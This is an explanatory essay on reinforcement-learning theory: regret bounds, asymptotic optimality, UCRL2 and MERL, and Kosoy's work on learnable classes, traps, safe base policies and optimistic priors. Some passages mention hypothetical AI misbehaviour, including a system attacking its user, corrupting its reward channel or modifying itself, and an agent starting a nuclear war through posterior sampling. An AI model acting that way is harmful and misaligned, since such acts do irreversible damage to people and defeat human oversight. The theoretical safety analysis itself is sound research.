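His answer also points to the main advantage that asymptotic optimality keeps. A Bayes-optimal agent's success can depend on a lucky prior. Suppose one lever is known to give a reward of 1/2 on every pull, and a second gives either 1 every time or nothing. With γ = 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent tries the second lever only if it assigns the favourable case a probability above about 1 per cent. If its prior says 0.5 per cent and the lever is good, the agent will get half the available reward forever, because it will never try the lever and discover its mistake. Inq, with the same prior, will eventually pull the lever and learn that it is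 good. Its theorem requires only that the prior have finite entropy and give the true environment a positive probability.

Leike and colleagues proposed posterior sampling with this advantage in mind. They argued that a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't explore enough to overcome the bias in its prior, and they wanted an agent that was optimal in an objective sense. An agent choosing between levers loses a few rewards while correcting a bad prior. But to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, an agent whose prior gives a 0.5 per cent probability to being able to fly must also test whether it can.

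## Regret bounds and what they guarantee

An agent that presses the wrong button and goes to Hell can still count as asymptotically optimal, because its benchmark falls with it. Regret keeps the benchmark at the start, so a loss stays on the agent's account for good. Over the first T steps, the regret of a policy π in an environment μ is

R(T) = (highest expected total reward of any policy in μ) − (expected total reward of π in μ)

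where both totals run from step 1 to step T.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed T, and an agent that learns nothing may well have regret proportional to T. Theorists look for sublinear bounds, under which the average loss per step, R(T)/T, goes to zero. An agent with sublinear regret eventually earns almost as much per step as one that knew the environment from the beginning. If the regret bound is c·√T, the average loss is at most c/√T, and halving this bound takes four times as many steps.

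### Worst-case and Bayesian regret

Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret across a class of environments. Bayesian regret, the average weighted by the prior, can't be larger than this and is often much smaller. Suppose an agent earns nothing in an environment where it could have earned 1 at every step. If its prior gives that environment a weight of 1 in 1,000, this failure adds only 0.001 per step to its Bayesian regret. A small Bayesian regret therefore guarantees little about how the agent performs in environments it considered unlikely.

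The two measures are more closely related in the limit. If the prior gives positive weight to each of a countable set of environments, Bayesian regret per step goes to zero exactly when regret per step goes to zero in every one of them. But regret per step may become small within a thousand steps in one environment and only after 10³⁰ in another, whereas a worst-case bound sets a single ceiling on regret for the whole class.

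Bounds in terms of time also yield bounds in terms of γ, which is the form Kosoy prefers. The discounted loss is a weighted average of the losses up to each time T:

normalised regret ≤ (1 − γ)² · [R(1) + γ·R(2) + γ²·R(3) + …]

If R(T) is at most c·√T for every T, the right-hand side is at most about 0.9·c·√(1 − γ), which goes to zero as γ goes to 1. Apart from the factor 0.9, this is the bound c/√T on average regret, R(T)/T, with T replaced by 1/(1 − γ).

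### Optimism in a finite Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always sees which state it is in, and what comes next depends only on that state and the agent's action. With S states and A actions, the agent has only S·A state-action pairs to learn about, and it can try each pair many times.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved the standard regret bound for this setting in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Their algorithm, UCRL2, relies on a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty:

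1. For each pair, it records the average reward and how often each next state followed, with a margin of error that shrinks as 1/√n after n visits.
2. It treats every MDP within these margins as plausible.
3. It finds the plausible MDP that allows the highest long-run average reward and follows the best policy for that MDP.
4. Once its visits to some pair have doubled, it updates the margins and chooses again.

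The margins are wide enough that, with high probability, the true MDP stays among the plausible ones. The model that UCRL2 picks then predicts an average reward at least as high as the true optimum, because the true MDP is among the candidates. The agent therefore has regret only if it earns less than the model predicts, in which case the model must be wrong about some of the state-action pairs the agent is visiting. Those visits narrow the margins, so the agent incurs regret only while it is still learning.

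To turn this into a bound, one has to add up the payments. After n visits to a pair, the estimated probabilities of the next states are off by about √(S/n) in total. Ending up in a worse state than predicted costs at most about D, where D is the time the agent may need to get from there to the better state, since it loses at most 1 per step on the way. So a visit costs about D·√(S/n). The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, which means that n visits to one pair cost about D·√S·√n, up to a constant. The total is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over the S·A pairs, and then it comes to about

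S·A × D·√S × √(T/(S·A)) = D·S·√(A·T)

Policy changes and runs of bad luck also add to the regret. But UCRL2 changes policy only when a count doubles, which happens about S·A·log T times, and these additions are small compared with the main term when T is large.

D is the diameter of the MDP, which *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as the largest expected number of steps from one state to another, over all ordered pairs of states, when the agent follows the fastest policy for each pair. An MDP with a finite diameter is called "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent can make a mistake that it can't undo, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

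For a small problem with D = 10, S = 20 and A = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret after a million steps is 10 × 20 × √(4 × 10⁶) = 400,000, or 0.4 per step. After a hundred million steps, the bound falls to 0.04 per step.

The figures are far worse when the constants are included. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) restates the full UCRL2 bound, which has a factor of 34 and a logarithm under the root. In the same 20-state problem, at 95 per cent confidence, it bounds the average loss per step at about 56 after a million steps and about 6 after a hundred million. Neither figure is informative, because no agent can lose more than 1 per step. The bound drops below 1 only after about 4.7 billion steps. UCRL2 may learn much faster than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

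Jaksch and his co-authors also proved a lower bound, showing that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(D·S·A·T) in some such MDP. In the example, this is an average loss of about 0.03 after a million steps, roughly a fourteenth of the upper bound. Later work has narrowed the gap. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) improves the upper bound to √(D·Γ·S·A·T), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) claims to match the lower bound up to logarithms. So does *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019), but its theorem applies only when T exceeds a threshold that involves the eighth power of D³·S. In the example, that threshold is more than 10⁶⁰ steps.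 These results establish how regret grows with the size of a problem, but they are a poor guide to how well an agent will do in any number of steps it could actually take.

### Environments in which nothing repeats

UCRL2 relies on averaging over repeated visits to the same state. In a general environment, an agent may never revisit a state, but it can still test models of the whole environment against what it observes.

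Optimism works here too, as Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter showed for very general classes of environments in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The reasoning is simplest with a finite list of N deterministic environments, one of which is the true one. The agent chooses the pair of environment and policy with the highest value from its present situation. It follows that policy until it observes something the chosen environment doesn't allow, then removes that environment from the list and chooses again.

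As long as its predictions hold, the agent receives the value it expected, which is at least the informed optimum because the true environment was also on the list. If its shortfall is above ε, a prediction must therefore fail within the effective horizon H. Each failure removes at least one environment but never the true one, so there are at most N − 1 failures and at most (N − 1)·H steps with a shortfall above ε. With 1,000 environments, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, that is about 300,000 steps.

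The problem is much harder in stochastic environments, because one surprising observation no longer refutes a model. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, solve it with an algorithm called MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning). MERL also starts from a list of N environments. At each step, it considers the policies that are optimal for some environment on the list, and finds the policy and the two environments for which the predicted values differ most. If the difference is at most ε/4, all the remaining environments predict similar values for each of these policies, so MERL follows the optimal policy for the first one. Otherwise, it spends about one horizon following the policy that produced the difference and compares the rewards with both predictions.

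The true value of that policy must be at least ε/8 away from one of the two predictions. One test proves little, but MERL keeps a running total of each environment's errors and removes the environment once the total is too large to be luck. With high probability, the true environment survives, and the number of steps at which MERL's shortfall exceeds ε is at most of order

N / (ε²·(1 − γ))

up to logarithms, when values lie between 0 and 1. For the same 1,000 environments, this is 40 million steps. With the constants from the proof, it is about 10¹⁷.

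The dependence on N is a more serious problem. Lattimore and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better on an arbitrary list of environments. The number of possible environments doubles with each extra bit allowed in their descriptions, and a list of all programs of up to 40 bits has about two trillion entries. UCRL2 avoids this growth because MDPs are structured so that what it learns about one state-action pair counts for or against infinitely many of them at once. For infinite classes, Lattimore and colleagues can replace N with the number of environments needed to approximate all the others to within ε, provided the class is compact, which roughly means that this number is finite for every ε. Without compactness, there is in general no finite bound.

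These results quantify the agent's mistakes, as regret bounds do, but measure each mistake from the agent's present situation, as asymptotic optimality does. For example, at the two-button panel, MERL's two candidate environments disagree as much as possible about what happens if it presses A, so it presses A at once to find out. If it lands in Hell, its shortfall there is zero, and it has no recorded mistakes.

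Zhou and co-authors study an agent that uses an optimistic form of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of actions without modelling the environment. They prove that the agent reaches a degree of competence in any environment, measured against policies that it could evaluate in the time available. With more time, it can match policies that take longer to evaluate. The time it needs is polynomial in the complexity of its state representation and in the time required to evaluate the best policy, and does not grow with the number of possible worlds.

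### When asymptotic optimality limits regret

Leike and colleagues connected the two standards in the same paper where they proved that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal. They showed that an agent's regret is sublinear if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, and the discounting meets three conditions.

An environment is recoverable if the agent's early behaviour matters less and less over time. Suppose one agent follows the best policy until step t, another follows the worst, and both play optimally from then on. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values from step t onward goes to zero as t grows. The panel with two buttons isn't recoverable, because the difference between Heaven and Hell stays at 1.

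The discounting conditions concern how much the agent cares about each step:

- Every step has positive weight. An agent that gave some steps no weight could waste them freely, and regret would count the waste.
- The weights never increase. If they swung up and down, the agent might make its costly mistakes whenever the weight was low.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its life on exploration. This excludes the weighting 1/t², under which the horizon is a fixed multiple of the agent's age.

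The proof first uses asymptotic optimality, which makes the agent's value nearly as high as possible from its current situation. Recoverability then ensures that its prospects there are almost as good as those of an agent that had made no mistakes. So from some time t₀ on, no policy has a discounted value more than ε above the agent's. A lemma converts this into a bound on undiscounted reward, under which regret after T steps is at most about t₀ + ε·T plus a small multiple of the horizon. Divided by T, this bound goes to ε as T grows, and ε can be arbitrarily small. But t₀ is unknown, so the theorem doesn't give a rate at which average regret shrinks.

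Geometric discounting, which uses a constant γ, satisfies the theorem's three discounting conditions, as Leike and colleagues say explicitly. The weights γᵗ are positive and decreasing, and the horizon is constant. Kosoy's remark that the theorem's conditions exclude geometric discounting is therefore wrong as a claim about these three conditions. *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, a 2006 paper by Hutter, also supports this. It shows that if the horizon grows no faster than the agent's age and the discounted value converges to a limit, the average reward converges to the same limit.

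The remark is nearly true of recoverability, however. Consider two rooms joined by a corridor that takes ten steps to walk. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives nothing. An agent with γ = 0.99 that finds itself in the wrong room loses about 10 per cent of its value by walking back, however late in its life this happens. Because the loss doesn't shrink over time, the environment isn't recoverable in the formal sense, even though the agent can always walk back. Leike and colleagues note that with a constant γ, a recoverable environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time went on. Some environments are still recoverable, such as a row of slot machines, where no choice leaves the agent in a worse position. But almost any environment where the agent has to travel is not. If the horizon grows, say in proportion to √t, ten steps become a negligible part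 of it and the two-room environment becomes recoverable. The two rooms also cause no trouble in Kosoy's limit, because the share of value lost by walking back vanishes as γ goes to 1.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. Suppose it must choose permanently between a reward of 0.6 at every step and ten steps of nothing followed by 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth only as much as 0.35 at every step from the start, so the agent takes the 0.6 and loses 0.4 per step after the first ten. Its regret grows linearly because regret is measured here in undiscounted reward, while the agent maximizes discounted reward.

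The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that plays badly only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on isn't asymptotically optimal in mean, but on the machine with two levers it makes 19 mistakes in its first million steps, so its regret is tiny. Asymptotic optimality in mean is stricter than sublinear regret about rare late mistakes, but more lenient about early ones.

### Why score an agent by its regret

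The best reason to prefer regret bounds is that they limit early losses, which asymptotic optimality allows. An agent that begins with a million random pulls at the two levers can still be asymptotically optimal, but its regret is about 500,000, and later pulls cannot reduce it. Leike and colleagues note that the worst-case regret for K levers over T pulls is of order √(K·T), which is about 1,400 here, so this agent fails to meet a regret bound of the usual order.

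A bound with a rate also lets a designer calculate what it guarantees for a particular problem, which a theorem with an unknown t₀ does not. The result may be discouraging, as it was for the problem with 20 states, but the designer can see which quantity makes it so bad and ask whether a different algorithm or a narrower class would help.

Finally, a worst-case regret bound holds in the environment the agent actually inhabits, as long as that environment belongs to the class. Kosoy thought this essential to any definition of intelligence. She argued that people worry a hostile AI would probably kill them in this universe, not merely in some counterfactual ones, so the theory should explain why a capable agent succeeds here. A high average over hypothetical worlds doesn't explain that. But if the actual environment is outside the class, the bound guarantees nothing, just as a Bayesian agent's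 good average gives no assurance if its prior was foolish.

Sublinear regret isn't always worth pursuing either. Leike and colleagues describe a set of levers in which one is known to give a reward just below the maximum, say 0.999, while exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 always pulls the known lever and loses 0.001 per step. Posterior sampling, if it draws a new sample after every pull, tries about 500 useless levers before it finds the best one. Over the first thousand steps, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1 and the sampler about 500. The sampler has lower asymptotic regret, but it is the better choice only if the agent will run for more than about half a million steps.

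### Performance bounds and knowledge of the world

A performance bound can also imply something about what an agent knows. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent, whatever its design, that does well enough at many different goals has in effect learned how its environment works.

The environments are finite, communicating MDPs whose rules never change. The agent receives a goal instead of a fixed reward. A goal can be a single outcome, such as reaching a certain state, a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between two such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Under the performance bound, the agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The failure rate δ is the counterpart of regret.

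One can then extract a model from the agent by offering it choices. Suppose we want to know how often action a leads from state s to state s′. We could give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: by trying a in s many times and seeing s′ at most k times, or by seeing it more than k times. The agent has to commit itself to one of them, and since its failure rate is limited, its choice shows which it can more probably achieve. Varying k locates the true probability P. The error in the estimate is at most

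√( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )

If P is 1/2, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if its goals have a depth of 10,000, its model must still be accurate to about 0.02. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on trained agents. The average error fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, and the recovered models were accurate even for agents that badly violated the theorem's assumptions.

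The result strengthens the case for performance bounds, because it shows that an agent can't meet a demanding one by luck or by rote. But it depends on the agent handling a variety of goals. An agent with one reward function can do without a model, as AIQI does when it predicts only its own rewards. The result also depends on the depth of the goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If P is 1 in 1,000, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is nearly five times P, so the agent may be quite ignorant of a disaster that happens once in a thousand tries. Finally, the agent "contains" a model only in the sense that its policy determines one, which leaves open whether the agent computes with anything resembling it.

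### The longest detour

The diameter is a maximum over all pairs of states, so one state that is hard to leave can raise the bound for the whole problem. Suppose the problem with 20 states includes a ditch that takes 10,000 steps to climb out of. D then rises from 10 to 10,000. To bring the bound on the average loss back to 0.04, again ignoring constants, the agent needs a million times as many steps, or 10¹⁴ instead of 10⁸. It needs this many even if a well-informed agent would never go near the ditch and a cautious one would fall in at most once.

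Several papers replace D with a quantity that can be smaller. *REGAL* (2012) uses a one-way diameter, which counts only the time to reach the best state. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* uses the span, the greatest difference in long-run prospects between any two states. The span is never larger than D and is much smaller if distant states are barely better than near ones. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* gives each state its own local diameter. These measures help when some states are remote and not worth reaching, but they help little with the ditch, because the agent's prospects in it are 10,000 steps worse than outside.

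A learner usually doesn't know the diameter D either. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. In one state, a safe action leads to an average reward of 1/2, and another action has a probability ε per attempt of giving access to an average reward of 1. If ε is positive, the diameter is 1/ε. If ε is zero, the diameter is infinite and the safe action is best. However many times the other action fails, the learner can't tell whether ε is zero or just very small. The paper proves that without prior knowledge, an efficient learner can't achieve logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite, though it can in a communicating MDP. The extra regret comes from trying an action that may never work.

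### Trial and error

In the proof for UCRL2, the agent's errors shrink because it visits each state-action pair repeatedly. In the worked example, a million steps allow an average of 12,500 visits to each of the 80 pairs. If we ignore constants, the bound falls below 1 only when T exceeds D²·S²·A. That takes 160,000 steps with 20 states and 4 × 10²⁰ steps with a billion states, and even a billion states would describe the world very crudely.

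The agent must also be able to recover from mistakes in its repeated attempts. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) say in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* that most algorithms with regret guarantees rely critically on every error being recoverable. Kosoy (2019) likewise observed in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known bounds either assume an environment without traps or divide the agent's life into episodes and reset the environment after each one. Both papers obtain bounds without this assumption by letting the agent turn to a trusted advisor. An agent without an advisor needs an environment where its mistakes are recoverable, so the usual regret bounds depend on the environment as much as on the agent.

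A tractable class of models may also fail to contain the real world. Appel and Kosoy point out that an exact Markovian description of the world would have an astronomical number of states, and that the world's computations far exceed those of any agent in it. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), they respond by letting a model leave part of the world unspecified. For each decision, such a model gives a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, and nature may pick any of them, differently each time and in response to what the agent has done. A household robot could have definite predictions about furniture and only loose constraints on people. Regret is measured against the reward that the best decision guarantees even if nature always picks the worst distribution the model allows. For problems with episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, they prove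 that regret over T episodes is at most of order H·√(S³·A·T), up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Regret is low against every true model in the class, so the agent also benefits when the world is more favorable than its most pessimistic model. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and the agent still gets a fresh start each episode.

### A world that reacts

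Both the informed optimum and the worst-case guarantee assume that there is a best policy the agent could have followed. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, think this is the wrong ideal for an agent that has to keep learning. If a fixed optimal policy exists and the agent finds it, it has nothing left to learn. If the world is far larger than the agent can represent, it will seem to keep changing, and no fixed policy the agent could hold will stay good. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly concludes from limits on computation that the regret of an agent with bounded capacity typically persists, however long it learns.

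Bowling and Elelimy also object that one can't estimate an agent's expected reward from the start without returning to the start. No reader, they point out, can go back to the state they were in before reading the sentence. They propose to judge agents by hindsight rationality, an idea from game theory that Morrill (2022), in *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, developed at length. As the agent acts, it passes through a series of situations, and each is in effect a new world that begins there. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's choice of policy, such as always using one particular policy instead. The agent's regret for not making a deviation φ is

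average over t = 1, …, T of [ (return over the next H steps from hₜ with φ) − (return over the next H steps from hₜ without φ) ]

where hₜ is the history the agent has actually reached. The agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this average goes to zero for each of them. The definition needs no assumption about states, resets or a stationary world.

A repeated game shows how this differs from the other measures. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent always defects, and its opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move. After the first round, the agent gets 0.2 every time. The usual measure of regret in games holds the opponent's moves fixed, and defection is the best reply to an opponent who keeps defecting,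 so the agent appears to have almost no regret. The informed optimum takes the opponent's reactions into account, and by that standard the agent loses about 0.4 per round. The agent also falls short under hindsight rationality, which starts from the history the agent has reached but lets the opponent react over the next H steps, because cooperating would soon earn it more than defecting.

Now suppose the opponent defects forever once the agent has defected. No deviation can then improve on 0.2. The agent's hindsight regret goes to zero, while its regret from the start still grows by about 0.4 per round. An agent in Hell has no hindsight regret. Like asymptotic optimality, the proposal measures only whether the agent is making the best of its situation, so it does not penalize the agent for getting into a bad one.

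Bowling and Elelimy argue that an agent which chooses with enough randomness can estimate what a deviation would have earned from its own experience, by reweighting the actions it took. They grant that adopting the deviation would have led the agent to different situations from those on record, but they consider it an advantage that their measure doesn't require knowing which ones. They concede that the measure can't rank agents, because two agents in the same environment reach different situations, and regret in one set of situations isn't comparable with regret in another. An agent that has ruined its prospects may have lower regret than one that has preserved them and is still learning how to use them. To compare agents, they use expected discounted reward, despite the weaknesses they had found in it.

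## Irreversible mistakes and the assumptions that make regret bounds possible

Most regret bounds assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it can't, a good bound can be impossible even with only two possible environments. A bound for a world with irreversible mistakes therefore requires some other assumption about that world. Kosoy and her critic disagreed about which assumptions are reasonable.

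### Learnable classes

Let V(π, μ, γ) be the value of policy π in environment μ from the start, and let V*(μ, γ) be the informed optimum there. A learning rule supplies one policy, πᵧ, for each value of γ. A class of environments is learnable if a single learning rule satisfies

V*(μ, γ) − V(πᵧ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1

for every environment μ in the class. The same rule has to work in all of them, because the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

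Kosoy calls such a rule a metapolicy. In some environments, regret goes to zero only if the policy changes with γ. Suppose an agent receives no reward until it presses a button, and pressing it after k steps gives a reward of 1 − 1/k at every step from then on. A policy that always waits 100 steps ends up 0.01 short of the optimum as γ goes to 1, and every other fixed policy also falls short. A rule that waits longer when γ is higher has regret that goes to zero. By this definition, a class with only one environment is always learnable, because the rule can use the best policy for that environment at each γ.

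Kosoy takes the limit in γ rather than in time so that early losses count. An agent that goes to Hell then loses everything at every γ, whereas under a limit in time the mistake would not count against it. She compares this to the study of algorithms, where theorists usually begin by asking how running time grows with input size, although any real input has a fixed size. A real agent likewise has a fixed γ, and a finished theory would have to state its regret at that γ.

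*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a countable class of environments is learnable if every finite subset of it is. If the environments are listed in order, then for each n there is a rule whose regret in all of the first n is below 1/n once γ is close enough to 1. As γ rises, a combined rule can use the rule for n = 10 until γ is high enough for the rule for n = 11, then switch to that one, and so on.

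If a class of environments is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policy learns it, provided the prior gives every environment some weight. No policy has lower Bayesian regret, so if any policy's Bayesian regret goes to zero, the Bayes-optimal policy's does too. Regret in an environment with prior weight w is at most 1/w times the Bayesian regret, so it goes to zero too. In a learnable class, then, the goal of vanishing regret gives no reason in principle to object to a Bayes-optimal agent.

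### No learning rule for two buttons

Button A on the panel leads to Heaven in environment X and to Hell in environment Y, and button B does the reverse. Let p be the probability that the agent presses A before the minute runs out. p is the same in both environments because the agent observes the same things in both until it presses a button.

The informed optimum is 1 in each environment. In X, the agent reaches Heaven only by pressing A, so its value is at most p and its regret is at least 1 − p. In Y, it reaches Heaven only by pressing B, which it does with probability at most 1 − p, so its regret is at least p. The larger of these two bounds is at least 1/2 for every p and γ, so no learning rule can bring the regret to zero in both environments, and the class isn't learnable.

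The agent can do no better than toss a coin, which gives it a regret of 1/2 in each environment. Without discounting, it loses about T/2 over T steps. Kosoy makes the general point that a trap forces a linear lower bound on regret, so sublinear regret is impossible even for some finite classes.

X and Y can each be described by a short program. A rule that learned all computable environments would have to learn both, which no rule can do, so the class of all computable environments is unlearnable. AIXI therefore has no regret bound over the environments in its own prior. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists this among the problems that traps create, since it is unclear what a rate of learning could mean in an unlearnable class.

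A class can still be learnable when its environments contain traps. Suppose a plate beside the panel correctly identifies the Heaven button, and reading it takes one harmless step. An agent that reads the plate and then presses the right button has a regret of 1 − γ, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Learnability depends on whether the agent can find out where the traps are before it reaches them. Kosoy notes that deciding whether a given prior allows this is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

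### Ignorance or chance

The proof depends on treating X and Y as two environments. If a fair coin inside a single environment, Z, decides where the buttons lead instead, neither button is a trap. An agent that presses either button at once achieves 1/2, which is the best that even an agent that knows Z can do. Its regret is therefore zero, and the class that contains only Z is learnable.

The agent faces the same danger whether it is certain of Z or gives X and Y equal weight, but its Bayesian regret is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Kosoy's point that traps depend on how one divides uncertainty between ignorance and chance therefore also applies to regret.

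A theorist can therefore eliminate regret just by redescribing the uncertainty. Any prior can be merged into a single environment that first draws a hypothesis at random from the prior and then behaves accordingly. The Bayes-optimal policy has no regret in this merged environment, however many traps the original hypotheses contained. A regret bound is therefore informative only if there is a good reason for how the uncertainty is divided between separate hypotheses and randomness within each one.

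In 2023, Kosoy used an example without traps to suggest a limit on regret bounds. An agent types bits into a terminal and gets no reward until it has typed the right password, after which it can collect a reward of 1 at every step. A wrong password sends it back to the beginning. If the password has 20 bits, an agent that tries the roughly one million possibilities one by one needs about ten million steps on average. But the environment has a short description, and an agent that knows the password can enter it in 20 steps. So no regret bound can be polynomial in the length of the environment's description and its diameter.

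The password is random, so the agent has no pattern to discover. Kosoy proposed counting such random information as chance, and counting only the structured part of an environment, which an agent can learn by finding regularities, as ignorance. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of information theory, has tools for separating the two. On the panel, this approach would probably count the location of Heaven as chance, because it is a single arbitrary bit. The regret would then vanish, although the agent would be in just as much danger.

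### From no traps to a safe base policy

Kosoy says that overcoming the problem of traps clearly requires prior knowledge about the environment. The simplest assumption, which the usual theorems make, is that there are no traps. But this assumption would exclude many of the cases for which Kosoy wants a theory. She considers traps central to the risks from advanced AI, since a system that attacks its user, corrupts its own reward channel or modifies itself harmfully may do irreversible damage. She also thinks that a theory without traps can't explain long-term planning.

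A weaker assumption is that the agent starts with a base policy that rarely falls into traps. The agent may then depart from this policy by a limited amount. Suppose the base policy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a trap over some period, and the agent chooses a policy that makes no course of events more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base policy. The agent's risk is then at most one in 1,000. The limit also applies to good outcomes, so if the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a brilliant plan, the agent's chance can be at most one in 1,000. Kosoy's 2018 agenda proposes a limit of this kind, which would be tighter for a riskier base policy.

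Kosoy didn't think it was very restrictive to assume that such a base policy exists. For any learnable class, the learning rule itself can serve as the base policy, so the assumption excludes no learnable class. The assumption becomes more interesting if the base policy must meet some further condition, such as requiring little computation.

The critic objected that the assumption excluded every environment in which the second law of thermodynamics holds, since nothing there can return from high entropy to low. Kosoy replied that it excluded only certain combinations of environments, not any particular one. A single environment is always learnable, and a decline that no policy can prevent isn't a trap. Either X or Y is acceptable without the other, but a theorist who wants to treat the two buttons alike has to exclude both.

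Safety alone isn't enough to make a class learnable. Suppose the panel has no deadline and the agent receives 1/2 at every step while it waits. Waiting is then a safe base policy. But at every step, the agent's rewards in X and Y add up to 1, because it gets 1/2 in both before it presses a button, and 1 in one and 0 in the other afterwards. Its values in X and Y therefore add up to 1. The informed optimum is 1 in each, so its regrets also add up to 1, and one of them is at least 1/2. Kosoy's results about advisors therefore assume an advisor who avoids traps and also has some minimum probability of taking the best action.

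It is also unclear where the base policy comes from. Children can rely on their parents to keep them out of danger, and parents learned from earlier generations. But if humanity as a whole is the agent, it has no parent to rely on. Kosoy suggested that human DNA contains some knowledge that evolution acquired, but pointed out that the regress has to end somewhere.

### Exploring the world in layers

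Kosoy also considered a way for the regress to end. She imagined a sequence of learners A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the last, in a world that meets these conditions:

1. A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step.
2. Once A₀ has run for T₀ steps, with ε₀·T₀ far below 1, A₁ can use what A₀ observed and fall into traps at a rate of at most ε₁.
3. The same holds for A₂ once A₁ has run for a while, and for every later learner.

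The learners in her example are evolution, then humanity as a whole, then individual people or small groups, and perhaps eventually advanced AI systems. Each inherits what the earlier ones learned and acts on the world more forcefully. The sequence could also represent stages in a single agent's exploration.

If A₀ has a risk of one in a million per step (ε₀) and runs for 10,000 steps (T₀), its total risk is about 1 per cent. The risk over the whole sequence is at most ε₀·T₀ + ε₁·T₁ + ε₂·T₂ + …, which guarantees safety only if the sum stays small. In a long sequence, the later learners must therefore add very little risk, even though they are the most powerful.

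Kosoy had doubts about this type of assumption. Applied to existential risks, it means that people will know enough to avoid each one by the time they face it. But whether an agent knows enough depends on which possibilities it still has to consider. The plate on the panel is enough if the agent's prior contains only worlds where the plate is accurate, but not if the prior also includes worlds where the plate names the wrong button. So the assumption concerns the prior as a whole, and Kosoy wasn't sure that it amounted to anything more than assuming that the prior is learnable.

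### An optimistic prior

Another approach is to build optimism into the agent's beliefs. Kosoy offered a tentative formula that gives less weight to environments in which the agent would do badly. It starts from an ordinary universal prior ξ₀, and the optimistic prior ξ must satisfy

ξ(μ) = ξ₀(μ) · exp(−β·R(μ)) / Z

where R(μ) is the regret in μ of an agent that has ξ as its prior, and Z rescales the weights to sum to 1. The agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ, apart from some random errors whose size depends on a second parameter, θ. A higher β represents more optimism about the agent's ability to learn, while θ represents optimism about how many errors the world will forgive.

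The agent's regret depends on its prior ξ, so ξ appears on both sides of the equation and must be a fixed point of it. Kosoy compared the result to the equilibrium of a cooperative game in which one player chooses the environment, the other chooses the policy, and both want low regret.

When mistakes lose little reward, the formula has little effect. On the machine with two levers, the agent that pulls the left lever first has a regret of 0 if the left lever is good and 1 − γ if the right one is. If γ is 0.99, β is 10 and there are no random errors, the formula changes the weights from 50 per cent each to 52.5 and 47.5 per cent.

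If the agent presses A on the panel with two buttons, its regret is 0 in X and 1 in Y. With the same β, the formula multiplies the weight of Y by e⁻¹⁰, which leaves the agent more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is in X. Given that belief, it should press A, so this prior reproduces itself. A prior that favours Y just as strongly also reproduces itself. In either case, the agent is almost certain which button leads to Heaven, although it has observed no evidence about this.

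The critic raised a harder case, in which an agent assigns a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. In each round, posterior sampling has a 5 per cent chance of drawing this hypothesis and starting a war. If the agent's beliefs never change, a war is more likely than not within 14 rounds. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the hypothesis first, because its initial policy of keeping the peace would lose value much faster if war were good than if war were bad. She suggested that this might be formalised as a search for a fixed point.

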